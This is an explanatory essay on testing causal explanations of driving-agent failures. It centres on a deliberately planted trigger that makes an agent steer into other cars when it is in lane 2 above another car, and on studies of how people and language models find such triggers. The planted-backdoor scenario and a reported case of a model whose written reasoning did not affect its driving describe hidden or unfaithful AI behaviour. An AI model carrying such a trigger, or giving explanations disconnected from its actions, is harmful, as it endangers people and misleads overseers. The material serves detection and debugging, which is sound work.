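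The preference for unusual causes matters most when a failure needs two conditions. In *Quantitative causal selection patterns in token causation*, Morris, Phillips and colleagues (2019) told 999 people about a game in which Joe wins a dollar only if he draws a green ball from one box and a blue ball from another. Joe wins, and participants rated how far they agreed that drawing the green ball caused him to win. They gave the green ball less credit when Joe was certain to draw it, although he needed both balls in either case. Their average rating, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.27 when every ball in the first box was green and 0.70 when every ball in the second box was blue.

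The preference reversed in a second experiment with 1,013 people, where either ball was enough to win. Participants then rated the green ball as more of a cause when it was more common. One model that Morris and colleagues tested gives these ratings for a factor A alongside another factor B:

both needed: rating of A = 1 − P(A) × (1 − P(B))

either enough: rating of A = P(A).

The model's predictions correlated with people's average ratings at 0.73 in the first experiment and 0.64 in the second, but the model did not predict the sharp changes when a draw was certain.

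Suppose the planted agent spends 90% of its time in lane 2 and is above another car 10% of the time. The first formula gives "lane 2" a rating of 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19 and "above" a rating of 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.99. Most people would probably say that the agent attacked because it was above another car. If the percentages were reversed, they would blame lane 2, even though the switch in the code would be the same.

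This habit can be useful in conversation. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) argues that a speaker should name the unusual factor when the outcome requires both factors, and the usual one when either is enough, because this helps a listener who wants to influence the outcome. The listener can often assume that the usual factor is already present. A failure report should still name both, because a factor that is usual on one road may be rare on another.

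The participants in these experiments knew the rules of the game, so a one-factor answer doesn't necessarily mean that someone has misunderstood the trigger. Asking about the combination directly can help, because separate ratings of "lane 2" and "above" may not reveal what someone thinks of "lane 2 and above". In *Plural Causes*, Konuk, Quillien and Mascarenhas (2026) studied 356 people's judgments of a game in which a player drew one ball from each of three urns and needed two coloured balls to win. The chances of drawing a coloured ball were 5%, 50% and 95%. Participants rated the 5% and 95% draws about equally as single causes, but they rated the 50% and 95% draws together as more of a cause than the 5% and 50% draws together. They therefore weren't just adding up or averaging their ratings of the single draws.

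### Predicting new runs

An explanation can fit old runs perfectly and still be useless. A list of the exact positions of every car in every crash would fit the recordings but predict almost nothing about the next run. New runs are a better test, as long as they include some that the explanation predicts will be safe. Testing only where it predicts failure would never expose an explanation that is too narrow, such as "lane 2 and above in dense traffic".

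Amitai and colleagues studied how well people test explanations using recorded clips. Their second study included 13 graduate students who had taken at least one course in AI or machine learning. Eight searched for clips with ASQ-IT, and the other five used HIGHLIGHTS, which showed them a fixed set of 40 clips chosen for importance and variety. Each participant thought aloud during an interview of about 45 minutes.

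The agent in the first task had a different planted fault, which made it start to favour the top lane after a trigger. Participants had to choose the trigger from four options. All eight ASQ-IT users found it by searching for one option after another. HIGHLIGHTS users had to wait for the options to appear in the clips, and one said their "decision was based on what I saw most". This amounts to choosing the condition that occurs most often in the recordings, which may only be correlated with the fault.

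In the second task, participants watched two clips of the agent that attacks other cars and proposed possible triggers. In the third, they used their system to test these hypotheses and then gave one final answer. Naming only the exact trigger scored 3 points, listing it among several hypotheses scored 2, a partly correct answer scored 1, and an unrelated answer scored 0. A final answer could not score 2 because it had to be a single hypothesis.

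| | ASQ-IT (8 people) | HIGHLIGHTS (5 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact trigger among first hypotheses | 2 | 4 |
| Mean score for first hypotheses | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Exact trigger as final answer | 4 | 1 |
| Mean score for final answer | 1.88 | 1.4 |
| Mean number of clips watched in the third task | 30 | 47 |

The choice of clips may help explain why three HIGHLIGHTS users gave up the right hypothesis for a more general one. Participants complained that HIGHLIGHTS tended to select moments close to crashes and didn't always show what led up to them. A system that selects important moments is also likely to leave out the uneventful driving that would refute "above alone".

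Neither watching more clips nor being able to search guaranteed the right answer. One of the three watched 108 clips, including repeats, and still answered wrongly. One ASQ-IT user went from a partly correct hypothesis to the exact trigger after two queries and eight clips. Another made three queries and watched 24 clips, but decided that a partly correct hypothesis was right and never proposed another.

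Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.56 for the difference in final answers, so the study can't show that ASQ-IT works better than HIGHLIGHTS. The p-value for the difference in first hypotheses, before either group had tested anything, is about 0.10, so the groups may have differed from the start, and ASQ-IT users had more room to improve. The study used one simulator, and the last two tasks used one trigger. The interviewer was one of the researchers who built ASQ-IT.

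It does support the narrower conclusion that some people can find a two-part trigger by searching for clips that would refute their hypotheses, and that people who can't get such clips sometimes abandon a correct answer.

However precise the query, ASQ-IT can only return situations the agent got into during recording, so it can't rule out a condition that was present every time the trigger occurred, such as a fast car behind. To test such a condition, a developer has to place the cars and rerun the simulation.

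### The same cause or only another crash

New failures support an explanation only if they happen for the reason it gives. *Bug2Scenario* tests this with 30 failures of the driving system Autoware in the CARLA simulator. For each failure, a language model describes the suspected cause, such as another road user blocking the car's route, and suggests new scenes that keep this cause but change other details. Fixed rules turn the suggestions into simulations. For comparison, the researchers gave the same language models only a summary of the scene and the type of failure.

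In one case, the car originally collided with another road user whose path conflicted with its own. The comparison method instead produced a scene in which the car ran a red light. A test that only counted failures would have accepted that scene.

Each method produced 180 scenes, and reviewers used videos and recorded data to decide whether the original cause was still at work.

| | Bug2Scenario | Comparison method |
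|---|---|---|
| Any failure | 94 | 87 |
| Clearly the same cause | 65 | 53 |
| Partial or borderline match | 34 | 27 |
| Not the same cause, or no failure | 81 | 100 |

Even with a description of the cause, about three in ten of the failures were not clear repeats of the original. *Bug2Scenario*'s advantage over the comparison method was statistically significant when borderline cases were included (p = 0.011), but not for clear matches alone (p = 0.104). When the original failure involved a collision, *Bug2Scenario* produced slightly fewer clear matches than the comparison method (11% of scenes against 15%).

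"The same cause" here means that a scene matched the language model's description, but nobody had tested that description by removing the suspected cause. If it described the planted agent's trigger as "above another car", reviewers could accept new attacks in lane 2 as examples of that trigger. Testing the description requires pairing scenes that keep the suspected cause with scenes that remove it.

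### Explanations from a language model with a simulator

A language model can also request changed runs itself. Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, present AXIS, which gives the model access to a driving simulator. The model receives a text description of a drive and a question, such as why a car changed lanes. It can then use four commands:

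- "Remove" deletes a vehicle from the start of the run.
- "What if" makes a vehicle take a different action from a chosen moment.
- "Add" puts in another vehicle.
- "What" looks up a vehicle's position and action at a given time.

After each result, the model writes a new explanation. It can continue for up to ten rounds, but most models stopped after about five.

In one scenario, another vehicle cut in front of the car and slowed down to turn right, so the car moved left. Without the simulator, GPT-4.1's explanation was that the other vehicle had moved ahead and created space for the car to overtake or keep its speed. This sounds reasonable but reverses the effect of the other vehicle, which had blocked the car's path. With AXIS, the same model produced the correct explanation, that the car had changed lanes to avoid that vehicle and keep its speed.

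Gyevnár and colleagues tested AXIS with five language models in ten scenarios. Five scenarios had ordinary traffic, two had another vehicle behaving irrationally, and three had vehicles hidden from view. A separate language model, Claude 3.5, rated each explanation's correctness from 1 to 5 by comparing it with an expert's, then used the explanation to predict the car's goal and next action. In each pair of numbers in the table, the first is the result without the simulator and the second is the result with AXIS.

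| Model | Correctness | Goal predicted correctly | Next action predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00, 3.23 | 59%, 73% | 59%, 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64, 3.18 | 50%, 73% | 59%, 45% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.14, 3.59 | 45%, 64% | 27%, 64% |
| o4-mini | 3.59, 4.23 | 55%, 68% | 59%, 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73, 4.00 | 50%, 50% | 59%, 50% |

Correctness rose for all five models, and goal prediction improved for four. Prediction of the next action improved for two models and got worse for three. Without any explanation, the judge correctly predicted 56% of goals and 53% of actions. The explanations written without the simulator therefore did not help the judge overall, even though it rated their correctness at around 3 out of 5.

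These gains are less certain than they look. The percentages imply only 22 questions per model, so GPT-4.1's improvement from 59% to 73% amounts to three more correct predictions. The comparison also favours AXIS, because Gyevnár and colleagues reported its best explanation from all the rounds, selected by the judge's ratings, while the models without a simulator had one attempt. If the ratings vary at random, the highest of five will usually be higher than a single rating, even if the simulations added nothing.

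The judge also often gave low ratings for completeness or trust to explanations that left out exact times and distances, which people might find unnecessary. A correctness rating measures agreement with an expert's explanation, so it would repeat any mistake the expert made. Gyevnár and colleagues recommend a study with human participants. For finding triggers, it would be more useful to have the judge predict the results of new interventions, then run those interventions to check its predictions.

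AXIS also did poorly with irrational drivers. The language models seemed to treat every driver as following the rules, and their queries never covered what would happen if a vehicle broke them. This would be a serious weakness with the planted agent, because a model could mistake an attack for an attempt to avoid something else.

### Right answers and right trajectories

Some driving programs write an explanation along with the path they plan to take. These vision-language-action models use camera images to produce both text and a trajectory. Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, tested whether the two agree, using recorded drives in Boston and Singapore. They divided the objects in each scene into three groups:

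- An *active* object affects the car now. Removing it over the previous two seconds would have changed the car's speed, acceleration or heading.
- A *dormant* object has no effect yet, but could have one within half a second, such as a pedestrian about to step onto a crossing.
- A *distractor* is visible but irrelevant, such as a car parked out of the way.

The benchmark has 7,285 questions about these objects, including what would happen if one changed, and 1,000 reference trajectories for changed scenes. The researchers tested ten driving models and three general vision-language models. Most had around 8 billion parameters, so larger models may do better.

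The best model, Cosmos-Reason-2, answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 45.8% for random guessing. Four of the 13 models scored below 40%, partly because answers in the wrong format counted as errors. The general models scored 18 percentage points higher on average than the driving models.

Across the 13 models, the share of questions answered correctly was almost uncorrelated with the error in the planned trajectory (−0.1). UniDrive-VLA planned the most accurate paths for the recorded scenes, with an average error of 0.68 metres, but ranked seventh at answering the questions. Its error rose to 2.90 metres when a question changed the scene. WiseAD had the smallest errors in changed scenes, although it answered only 39% of the questions correctly. Other models kept to their original path, swerved wildly or stopped by default.

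A model's correct answer about a scene is weak evidence that its driving depends on the object it names. In a more direct test, Chembu and colleagues replaced the written reasoning of the model Alpamayo-1.5 with contradictory instructions, and its planned path stayed the same. They tested only one scene, so the result doesn't show that the model's reasoning never affects its driving.

The benchmark's answers are also less certain than those from a simulator. Nobody can remove a pedestrian from a recorded street, so the labels depend on human judgment, and software generated the reference trajectories. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted each scene's causal graph, and reviewers corrected 46% of the drafts. In 90% of these corrections, they changed whether an object counted as active, dormant or a distractor, most often because the model had listed a distractor as a cause. These errors are a good reason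 to treat a language model's list of causes as hypotheses.

### Acting on the explanation

Preventing the failure is a stronger test of an explanation than describing the failure, but a repair can work even if the explanation behind it is wrong. Suppose a developer forbids one of the suspected conditions. The table uses the invented log of 1,000 runs, 200 of which contained the trigger.

| Forbidden condition | Runs with the trigger that it prevents | Other runs that it affects |
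|---|---|---|
| Lane 2 and above | 200 | 0 |
| Above | 200 | 50 |
| Lane 2 | 200 | 100 |
| Dense traffic | 160 | 250 |

The first three repairs look the same if the developer only counts attacks, but they differ in the last column. The developer should therefore also check whether a narrower repair would have worked.

Removing the switch to policy B is the best repair, but it is a poor test of the trigger because the attacks would stop whichever condition had activated the switch. To check the trigger, the developer has to leave the switch in place and change the conditions. Checking that the switch is the defect does require removing it and then putting the agent back in lane 2 above another car.

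### Recovering a planted trigger

Planting a trigger tests the method used to find the explanation. If the method finds ten out of ten planted triggers, its explanation of a failure with no planted trigger deserves more trust, but could still be wrong.

A method that finds the trigger in a test agent is more likely to explain a natural failure correctly if the two failures are similar. The trigger in the ASQ-IT study had two parts, worked every time and used conditions already in the menus. A natural failure might depend on speed, how long a condition lasts, or something nobody recorded. A useful set of test agents would include some triggers of these kinds. It should also include agents that fail only at random, to check whether the method reports triggers that don't exist.

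### A worked report

A developer's report on the planted agent might read as follows. The figures are invented.

The claim is that the agent starts steering at other cars when it is in lane 2 and a car in a lower lane is within 10 metres along the road. Neither condition is enough by itself. The claimed defect is a switch in the agent's code that hands control to policy B.

An attack occurred in all 20 unchanged repeats of the original failing run. Moving the blue car back 40 metres before the agent entered lane 2 prevented the attack in all 20 repeats with the same seeds. The developer then placed the cars in four arrangements. Each had the same mix of speeds and traffic densities, and another car was always within reach.

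| Arrangement | Runs | Attacks | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane 2 and above | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Lane 2 only | 100 | 0 | 2 |
| Above only, in lanes 1 and 3 | 100 | 0 | 2 |
| Neither | 100 | 0 | 2 |

A program confirmed that the trigger never occurred in the last three groups. The developer also correctly predicted whether an attack would start in each of 60 new runs, half with the trigger and half without. After the developer removed the switch, 100 new runs in lane 2 above another car produced no attacks and two collisions.

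*Rivals excluded.*

| Rival explanation | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Above alone | No attacks in 100 runs above another car in lanes 1 and 3 |
| Lane 2 alone | No attacks in 100 runs in lane 2 with no car below |
| Either one | No attacks in either of those groups |
| Dense traffic | Attacks in 20 out of 20 extra runs with only one other car on the road |
| A fast car behind | Attacks in those same 20 runs, where the road behind was empty |
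| No external trigger | Moving the blue car, and changing nothing else, prevented the attack |

The agent never attacked in 300 runs without the trigger, but its attack rate in situations like these could still be as high as about 1%. The runs lasted only a few seconds, so they could have missed a second trigger that takes longer to act. All the runs used one simulator and speeds between 20 and 30 metres per second. The agent attacked when a car was 9 metres along the road but not when it was 11 metres along, so the threshold could be anywhere in between. The collisions that remained after the repair came from policy A misjudging gaps, which needs a separate investigation.
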